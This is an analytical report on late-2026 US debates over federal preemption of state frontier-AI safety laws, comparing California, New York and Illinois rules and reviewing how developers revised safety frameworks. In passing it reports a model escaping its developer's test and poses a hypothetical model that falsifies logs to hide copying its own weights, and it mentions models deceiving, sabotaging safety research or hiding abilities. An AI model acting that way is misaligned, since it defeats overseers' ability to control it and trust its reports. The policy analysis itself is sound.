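This kind of pressure probably works best on legislators from the president's own party. In Illinois, where Democrats control the government, legislators passed a stricter frontier law three months later.

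### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would have imposed federal duties in place of the state rules it displaced. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* links the draft's timing to Illinois, whose legislature had just passed SB 315. Trump signed an order on AI security the same week.

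For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have affected AB 2013, the state frontier laws and part of California's AI Transparency Act. DLA Piper writes more cautiously in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the language "could" preempt the three frontier laws. This caution is justified because some of SB 53's duties begin when a developer releases a model or uses it internally, and a state might have argued that these duties concern deployment.

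The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, would have run the new safety system. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules and chosen to receive developers' confidential information. The office compared this with the Clean Air Act, but that act generally lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution, while Trahan's draft would have suspended stricter state rules on AI development.

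#### Objections to the draft

Some of the draft's critics wanted federal regulation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it preempted too much state law.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the draft relied on testing methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist and that the institute expected to take years to develop. If preemption began at once and CAISI needed two years to prepare, the country would have working federal rules for only the last of the three years. Congress could avoid this by starting preemption only when the federal system was ready.

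On 16 June, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Resistance to federal preemption came from both parties, since Republican legislators can dislike AI regulation and still want their own state to decide.

### The July bill

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) described duties that would vary with a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. The bill's coverage depended partly on how much a company spent on AI research and development, so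 it could have covered some companies that SB 53's revenue test misses.

The bill would still have replaced state rules with a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of the audit nonprofit AVERI welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement reposted by Capitol Releases. State rules on other subjects, such as training data, may therefore have been more likely to survive than under the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and noted that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. If the bill had also displaced SB 53's whistleblower rights, employees could have had less protection than before.

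### The rival bill in the Senate

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

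The draft would also override state AI laws, but its text has not been published, so it is unclear which ones. In exchange, it would set federal controls stronger than those in SB 53. It has much in common with California's vetoed SB 1047.

In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) called this bill the most likely vehicle for action in 2026. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In the House, committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

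### What moved Congress

Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Administration officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months began to take them more seriously. The escape of OpenAI's models in July then gave legislators a concrete example. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, called a model's escape from its developer's test that week "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

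Some Republican leaders were not persuaded. In September, after further warnings from the industry, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate", and Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

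These events better explain the growing interest in federal safety rules than the retreat from preemption. The July FRONTIER Act came after Mythos and during the OpenAI disclosures, yet it still overrode state laws. Trahan released a summary of her revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, a little over two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic framework would probably replace the bipartisan deal if Democrats took the House. Preemption had been part of that deal's appeal to Republicans, and Trahan had less need to offer it after the election.

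### The position in early December 2026

By 4 December, there were three bills before Congress or in draft that would regulate frontier developers without overriding stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the absence of such preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None of the proposals below is law.

| Proposal | Main federal control | Effect on state laws | Sponsors and status |
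|---|---|---|---|
| Original FRONTIER Act | Audits and incident reports | Would override some | Both parties; introduced in July |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Duty of care; power to block models | Would override state AI laws | Both parties; talks stalled in September |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation; power to block models | Stronger laws remain | Trahan; no Republican formally on the bill |
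| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Stronger laws remain | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat; announced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators and binding safety standards | Stronger laws remain | Two House Democrats and one Republican; discussion draft |

All three newer bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least, since it contains no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SI Force, a White House body, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect. The administration has therefore moved towards some of the controls it opposed when states proposed them.

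The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Government staff would test models inside the companies before internal or public use, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start, so state laws would remain the main binding rules until then.

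Under any of the three bills, federal law would set a minimum and states could set stricter rules. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if the federal deadline were longer. But a state could not enforce a rule that made it impossible to obey federal law, because implied preemption applies even when Congress writes no preemption clause.

Congress could still preempt state AI laws. Bills not enacted by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Republicans can therefore still demand preemption in exchange for their support.

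## Do the state laws form a patchwork?

Critics of state AI laws often call them a patchwork, a word that covers three different complaints:

- *Contradictory duties.* A company cannot obey one state's law without breaking another's.
- *Duplicated duties.* A company can obey every law, but only by doing similar work several times, such as sending the same report to several offices in different formats.
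- *Uncertainty.* A company cannot tell what the law will require by the time it has finished preparing.

A contradiction between state laws would be the best reason for Congress to step in, because a company could not comply with both. Duplicate requirements cost companies money, but states could reduce the duplication by agreeing on common forms. Uncertainty about the rules can come from the federal government as well as from the states.

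### The three frontier laws compared

California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The details below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same as California |
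| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
| Incident clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Regulator | Cal OES; attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
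| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The definitions match almost word for word because legislators copied them. Much of the RAISE Act's final text comes from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Connecticut's new whistleblower rules use the same compute and revenue thresholds (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). According to CSIS, many of the same companies, experts and advocacy groups took part in debates in different states.

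In substance, the three laws are closer to what Davis Wright Tremaine calls a "de facto national compliance standard" than to the "emerging patchwork" that Levi and colleagues see. None of the three forbids anything that another requires, so a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each rule. It can write one safety framework in the detail New York requires, and publish one release report with its risk summaries in the machine-readable format that only Illinois requires.

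CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, warned of a "medley of compliance burdens" in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). But the paper compared SB 53 with the New York bill as legislators had passed it that June. Hochul's amendments later removed most of the differences the paper listed, though not the difference in reporting deadlines.

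Small differences between the laws can still cause mistakes. CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the act sets 72 hours, so a developer that relied on CSIS could file 12 days late.

### One incident, four reports

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer learns that a model it uses internally has falsified its activity logs to hide an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server. Nobody is hurt, but the company reasonably believes the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The model did this during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke deception, so the event is a critical safety incident in all three states.

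| Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's attorney general | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| California's Cal OES | Tuesday 16 March |

The developer must file four reports in three states, with two deadlines. California's deadline could fall later than 16 March, because it is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, and a company might argue that it only suspected one on 1 March.

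All four reports can be the same document. The statutes require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and the reporting systems the states must set up also have to cover whether internal use was involved. The simplest course is to send one page to all four offices by Thursday morning and amend it if the facts change. California's longer deadline then has little practical value, since the company has to tell New York and Illinois first.

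If the incident also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by Tuesday morning. The three laws word this duty almost identically, and none specifies an authority in its own state, so one call might satisfy all of them. Developers that sell in Europe already face more varied deadlines. CSIS lists four in the European Union's code of practice, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

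Routine filings will probably take more work than incident reports, which should be rare. California, New York and Illinois each require summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from using its models internally, normally every three months, so a developer could send 12 a year. The yearly Illinois registration and copies of the audit report for two Illinois offices bring the total to 15, or 16 when the New York registration is also due. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule for the summaries on its own, but New York and Illinois must agree to any change.

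This is duplication, but a company with $500 million in revenue can manage it for three states. It would be harder to justify if every state copied New York, because a developer would then send 200 summaries a year and keep 50 registrations up to date for little extra safety.

### Laws on the use of AI

State laws differ more in substance for businesses that use AI than for frontier developers, and there are far more of those businesses. A retailer with stores in Colorado, Illinois, Texas and Utah, for example, might use an AI tool to rank job applicants and a chatbot to answer their questions. From 2027, Colorado will require the retailer to notify applicants, explain a rejection within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Illinois prohibits tools with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one, while Texas prohibits only intentional discrimination. Utah requires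 the chatbot to disclose that it is AI if an applicant clearly asks.

The retailer can obey all four laws, but no single document or procedure covers them all. It could give every applicant the notice and explanation that Colorado requires, but it would still have to check the tool's results to comply with Illinois law.

The rules on discrimination come closest to a contradiction. If the tool rejected more women than men and the retailer raised women's scores to comply with Illinois law, Texas might treat that as intentional discrimination. The retailer can avoid the problem by removing the cause of the gap, such as a penalty for career breaks, from every applicant's score. Employers faced this tension long before AI, because federal law restricts unintentional discrimination in hiring but bars them from adjusting test scores by race or sex.

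The best-supported complaint from these businesses is about uncertainty. Colorado passed its act in 2024, delayed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, and companies were still waiting for final rules this autumn. Some developers have faced similar uncertainty. California rewrote its labelling requirements eight weeks after they took effect, and a federal appeals court is considering xAI's challenge to the training-data law.

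| Laws | Contradictory duties | Duplicated duties | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | None apparent | Yes, mainly in filings | Considerable, because of new state and federal proposals |
| Training data and labelling | None apparent | Little so far, since California's rules dominate | High |
| Chatbots | None apparent | Some, especially on age checks | Moderate |
| Automated decisions | Some tension over unintentional discrimination | Yes, with real differences in procedure | High |

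The federal government contributes to the uncertainty about frontier laws. A developer preparing for Illinois's 2028 audit does not know whether Congress will override the requirement first. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* found it unclear whether the administration would use Trump's December 2025 order to challenge the three laws, and Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement leaves Illinois's law more exposed to a challenge than the others. New York also adds to the uncertainty because its office can create further reporting duties by rule.

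### What compliance costs

The official estimates mostly cover costs to governments. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. This is only a rough guide, because it included the cost of reviewing incident reports, a job the final law gave to Cal OES. The analysis did not estimate developers' costs.

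In New York and Illinois, large developers will pay for the state's oversight. If each state spent $2 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each developer would pay a total of $800,000 a year. Its own compliance staff would probably cost more, but even ten people at $300,000 each would cost only 0.6% of revenue at a company just over the revenue threshold for a large developer.

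Much of this work predates the laws, since most leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any state required them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that SB 53 largely writes into law what the major companies already claim to do. The bill's sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". But the sponsors had a reason to play down the burden, and a company that only claimed to follow these practices would have higher compliance costs.

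Industry figures are far larger. CCIA has advertised a "$600 billion AI abundance dividend" from federal preemption of state laws. The frontier laws could account for only a small fraction of that. If ten developers each spent $10 million a year complying with them, the total over ten years would be $1 billion. The $600 billion estimate must depend mainly on assumptions about other state laws and how much economic growth they prevent. It is therefore a forecast for the whole economy and gives little indication of what a developer pays to comply.

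The burden is more plausible for businesses that use AI. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes a state fiscal analysis of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. The state water board alone said the bill could cost it millions of dollars. Agencies that want a larger budget may overestimate the cost, but unlike the frontier laws, the bill would apply to many ordinary organisations. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of revenue at small organisations. A $50,000 legal review is 1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $5 million, and 0.01% for one with $500 million.

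### The case for one federal rule

The most sympathetic argument for a single rule is that differing state laws burden small companies. Engine, which lobbies for startups, makes this argument, as does the American Innovators Network, a coalition backed by venture investors who profit when startups grow. The network's director, Jeremy Kudon, objected to Illinois's audits when the bill was in committee, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. But those audits apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The argument applies much better to laws on hiring tools and chatbots, which a startup may have to follow in every state where it has customers.

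Supporters of federal control also object to one state making policy for the whole country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws reach effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because people in the three states can use its models. If developers adopt New York's strictest rules everywhere, New York's legislators would be setting policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out. The convergence Davis Wright Tremaine describes strengthens this objection.

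Frazier (2025), a legal scholar, told a House hearing that frontier models are a matter for the federal government because they threaten national security and economic stability. Federal agencies have classified information about weapons programmes and foreign hackers that a state emergency office generally lacks. CSIS notes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to test models before release, while California's Justice Department planned to hire eight people. These federal advantages are a convincing reason for the federal government to do the testing, but a weaker reason to abolish state disclosure rules, since all three states can pass incident reports to federal officials.

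The Trump administration argues that state regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The Next Web describes open models, many of them Chinese, as only months behind the best closed ones, so a delay of a few months could matter. But none of the three state laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. The argument is stronger against proposals such as California's moratorium on self-improving AI, which could slow a company down.

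Developers and their trade groups have a financial interest in weak rules as well as uniform ones, because a weak federal rule would save them more than a strict one. A company that asks for uniformity without saying how strict the rule should be may mainly want less regulation.

### The case for state law

Defenders of state laws point out that Congress has not passed a general law on frontier safety. According to eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Hochul made this point when she signed the RAISE Act, saying it created "a unified benchmark" with California while the federal government lagged behind. Overriding the state laws before a federal replacement is ready would leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now.

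States can also try different designs. CSIS finds that the strictest proposals failed while more modest ones became law, and it thinks Congress should learn from these attempts. Illinois, for instance, will show whether independent auditors can find problems that a company's own reports leave out. But comparing results between states will be difficult because the same few developers operate in all three states and will probably follow the strictest rules everywhere, leaving no group of companies that follows only California's law. The experiments may show whether a rule is workable, but they are unlikely to show which state's law makes models safer.

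A stronger argument is that a federal ceiling could be too weak. If Congress had made SB 53 the maximum in 2025, Illinois could not have required audits, and California could not now widen its incident reports in response to the Hugging Face hack. CSIS describes the measures the frameworks share as a "minimum common denominator". Jonathan Iwry, of a University of Pennsylvania lab that studies AI governance, told Capitol News Illinois that people should see transparency, testing and auditing as "foundational safeguards rather than the upper limit of accountability".

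State politicians who make these arguments are defending their own power as well as their laws. Advocacy groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project helped sponsor SB 53 and want it to survive, though they don't sell AI models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, and mandatory audits would increase demand for its expertise. In the *Guardian*, he told companies that they could not complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails".

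### Federal floors, equivalent rules and "reverse federalism"

One compromise is a federal floor, which would leave stronger state laws in place. Three recent bills in Congress take this approach. A floor would protect people in states without an AI law, but by itself it would add to the duplication. In the March 2027 example, the developer would have to send a fifth report to a federal agency.

Developers could file fewer extra reports if states accepted compliance with equivalent rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that New York's law, like those of California and Illinois, has a clause that lets a developer follow an approved federal standard in place of some state duties.

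If Congress required incident reports and audits, and all three states approved the federal rules, the developer in the example would file two reports instead of five, one with the federal agency and a copy with New York, which requires it. If the federal rules did not require audits, Illinois could not approve them, and the developer would also have to report to both Illinois offices, for a total of four reports.

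The states keep control of this process, because their own officials decide which federal rules qualify. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses may also make a court less likely to find that a future federal law implicitly displaces the state ones. But the clauses cover only federal rules. New York does not accept a report filed in California, even though both states use the same definition of an incident. A shared form and a single filing address would remove most of the duplication without weakening any state's law, and the states could set them up without Congress.

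OpenAI's "reverse federalism" relies on states to build the national standard first. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company has endorsed the three-state model as the basis for that standard. The Next Web reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, possibly in early 2027. OpenAI would benefit from uniform rules that it can easily afford, but its support for Illinois's audits suggests it is not simply seeking the weakest standard available.

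The approach depends on states continuing to copy one another. According to CSIS, Michigan's bill would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing, require outside audits, and let companies decide whether and how to report incidents. If Michigan passed it unchanged, a developer could fall under its rules without counting as a large frontier developer under California, New York or Illinois law.

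## What developers changed in their documents and tests

The clearest change since SB 53 took effect is in companies' documents. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI published safety frameworks that name the statute, while Google, Meta and Microsoft revised frameworks they already had. There is much less evidence that state law has changed how companies test their models.

### How to tell whether a law caused a change

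A state law is more likely to have caused a change if the company cites the law, acts close to the law's deadline and had not done the same thing before. It is less likely to be the cause if something else explains the change equally well, and developers faced several other pressures at the same time.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety framework and a report on each powerful model. An August 2025 version of a template framework from METR (2025) drew mainly on the EU code, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Companies had also agreed to let government institutes test their models. In a policy blueprint, OpenAI listed the EU code, White House voluntary commitments, and its work with the federal testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute as existing foundations. The incidents of July 2026 then gave companies a reason to tighten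 their testing regardless of what the law required.

Suppose a developer first invited outsiders to check its test environments in September 2026. SB 53 had been in force for eight months by then, but the Hugging Face break-in would better explain the decision unless the company cited the law.

### The new frameworks

#### Anthropic

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, along with model weight security and incident response.

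Anthropic named SB 53 as the reason for the document, but wrote that much of it "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains in place as a separate voluntary policy. SB 53 therefore very probably led Anthropic to write the new document, but not to adopt most of the practices in it.

By July 2026, Anthropic listed harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence an election, among the risks the framework covers. The December announcement had not mentioned it. Anthropic probably added it because of the EU code, which includes this risk, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not.

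#### OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Until then it apparently relied on its older Preparedness Framework, since it explained what that policy meant in response to a February accusation that it had broken the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under California's SB 53, and some of its terms closely follow that act. It also serves as the public summary required by the EU code. OpenAI will review the document every year and publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework sorts models into three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For example, a model reaches the second weapons tier if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

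The framework is less definite about internal use and outside experts, both of which SB 53 requires it to cover. A company could keep its promises on both while doing very little. OpenAI applies its risk process to released models and "in some cases" to internal models that might get around oversight, and it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, reserves its voluntary policy for practices that go beyond the law. This division lets a company put detailed promises in the voluntary policy and broader ones in the legally enforceable document. SB 53's ban on false statements still covers the voluntary policy, but a company that abandons a plan has not necessarily lied about it.

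#### xAI

The framework that xAI (2025) published on 30 December 2025 quotes the statute's definition of catastrophic risk and states that it complies with the act. xAI promised to review risks such as evasion of oversight before it used a model extensively in-house. It also set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited questions about biology and chemistry. In a test with 200 such questions, it could answer at most nine.
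- Its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have passed.

The second limit was very lenient, but outsiders could at least compare both with published results.

Six months later, both limits were gone. The framework xAI (2026) issued on 30 June uses the vocabulary of the EU code and does not mention California's act. It also drops the section on third-party review and the promise about internal use. xAI promises to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but does not say how much risk is acceptable. It refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without describing any. OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, contains the same sentence but does describe tiers.

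Parts of the June document are stronger. xAI now plans its security around state-sponsored thieves, whereas in December it claimed only to be able to stop criminals and others without government backing. It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. But if xAI relies on this document in California, the attorney general could ask whether it still covers all the subjects that SB 53 requires. The law also requires a published justification for material changes, and the June document does not explain why xAI removed the limits.

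#### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google published version 3.0 of its framework a week before Newsom signed SB 53, and Google DeepMind replaced it on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds a lower set of warning levels. One applies when a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal uses such as automating AI research.

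The new version also describes the company's internal governance, another subject on SB 53's list, but only in a single paragraph that does not name the people or committee who can stop a release. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the warning levels and stronger security but called the governance section "thin". The framework's overview, governance and disclosure sections do not present any of these changes as a response to California, though a footnote links to Anthropic's announcement about SB 53. The changes could equally be a response to the EU code.

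On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with a "significantly updated and more rigorous version", as it described it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta connected the update to the growing abilities of its models. Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) in February, a year after the 2025 version. SB 53 requires a yearly review, but a year is also an ordinary interval for revising a company policy, so the timing is weak evidence that the law prompted Microsoft's update.

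| Company | Framework after SB 53's passage | Earlier voluntary policy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, still in use | Separate document for regulators |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Preparedness Framework, still in use | Separate document for California and the EU |
| xAI | Framework of December 2025, rewritten in June 2026 | Safety policy of August 2025 | First version cites SB 53; second drops numerical limits |
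| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Lower warning levels and a governance section |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Frontier AI Framework | Broader update under a new name |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2026 | Version of February 2025 | Revision after one year |

### System cards and risk reports

The leading developers had little reason to redesign their system cards for SB 53 because their existing cards could satisfy the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

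Some cards reported outside testing well before the law. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described tests by the research organisation Apollo Research, which had advised against releasing an early version of the model. A 2026 card that names an outside evaluator is therefore not evidence that Anthropic changed its practice.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), a long release report published under its new framework, concludes that safeguards reduced the model's catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Meta had announced the report on 8 April, but the published version is dated 28 April, so it may be a revision. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the time of deployment, so the date of the first version would matter in any dispute.

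Anthropic made a more substantial change by publishing Risk Reports separately from its system cards, under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. A system card describes one model or family of models, while a Risk Report also examines how harm could occur, what the company is doing to prevent it, and whether development should continue. Anthropic issues a Risk Report every three to six months, and outsiders review it.

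SB 53 does not require public reports of this kind or outside review of them, and Anthropic presents both as voluntary. The timing might suggest a connection with the law's quarterly summaries on internal use. Staff already had to prepare material for the state, which may have made the work easier to justify inside the company, but this does not fully explain the publication or the outside review.

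### Whether testing changed

A company can improve its testing by running new tests, testing earlier or giving outsiders more access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the best overview of all three, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI.

The index credits OpenAI with a broad set of tests and varied outside testing, and Anthropic with strong tests of whether models can do AI research or scheme against their developers. It also notes that Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations. None of these findings shows that state law led to this testing.

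Five months after SB 53 took effect, none of the nine companies in the index had run human uplift trials on the flagship models the index examined. These trials compare two groups of people attempting a dangerous task, or a safe substitute for it, one with the model's help and one without. The difference in their results shows how much the model helps, which a biology quiz cannot measure directly. SB 53 does not require these trials.

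Almost no company had an independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of the outside evaluators that tested their models, and SB 53 sets no standard for evaluators' independence.

OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside testing took place relative to internal use. It reported that the testing finished only after its own staff had used the model broadly for a period. SB 53's internal-use rules were meant to make this practice safer.

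Companies may have made changes that the public cannot see. For example, a company may have started assessing its internal use of its models because of SB 53, but its summaries to Cal OES are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they describe new tests or old ones.

The public evidence fits CSIS's finding that the state laws mostly mirror existing industry practice. Anthropic names CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and METR among its outside testers, and worked with them voluntarily. SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to misdescribe such tests or skip ones it has promised, but gives the company no direct reason to add tests that neither the law nor its own framework requires.

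### Alleged breaches and OpenAI's reply

A case from before SB 53 took effect suggests that voluntary promises could fail. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated it. AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks safety practices, drew attention to the case. xAI could not face a penalty under SB 53 because the law was not yet in force.

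The first prominent accusation under the law concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered OpenAI's commitment in its Preparedness Framework to add safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group found no sign that OpenAI had added these safeguards before release.

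OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the promise did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

If the system card only explained an unclear sentence, OpenAI may have complied, but if it changed the promise, OpenAI would have needed to publish a revised framework and a justification. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, did not think the original wording was ambiguous. The timing also looks convenient, because the clarification came out on the same day as the model and removed an obstacle to its release.

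Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to decide how autonomous the model was. It had no definitive test, so it used substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's assessment, though a model that does well on such tasks may not be able to work alone for days.

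OpenAI wrote in its May framework that it had sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. It was less cautious about autonomy in February. The May framework would also make a similar complaint harder to bring, because it describes three tiers of cyber ability without tying particular safeguards to each one. OpenAI instead promises measures that suit the model and reduce its risks to an acceptable level.

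Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called OpenAI's alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary. The criticism is fair if the breach occurred. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law, since a company that writes an unclear promise can later argue for whichever interpretation favors it.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no SB 53 penalty or lawsuit over the release is publicly known. Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, but the state would have to prove more than one violation to get that much. The closest known step towards enforcing the law is the attorney general's later investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

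Other states have used different powers. Fifteen states have demanded answers from OpenAI about the hack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive over alleged deceptive practices, including marketing ChatGPT to children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Neither action tests whether a court will hold a developer to its frontier safety framework.

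### Whether enforceable promises became weaker

xAI's removal of its numerical limits is the best evidence that SB 53 has encouraged vaguer promises. The limits were in a document written to comply with SB 53, xAI had reportedly broken its own policy before, and it deleted them within six months. The EU code does not easily explain the deletion, because OpenAI wrote a framework for the same code and included fairly specific tiers.

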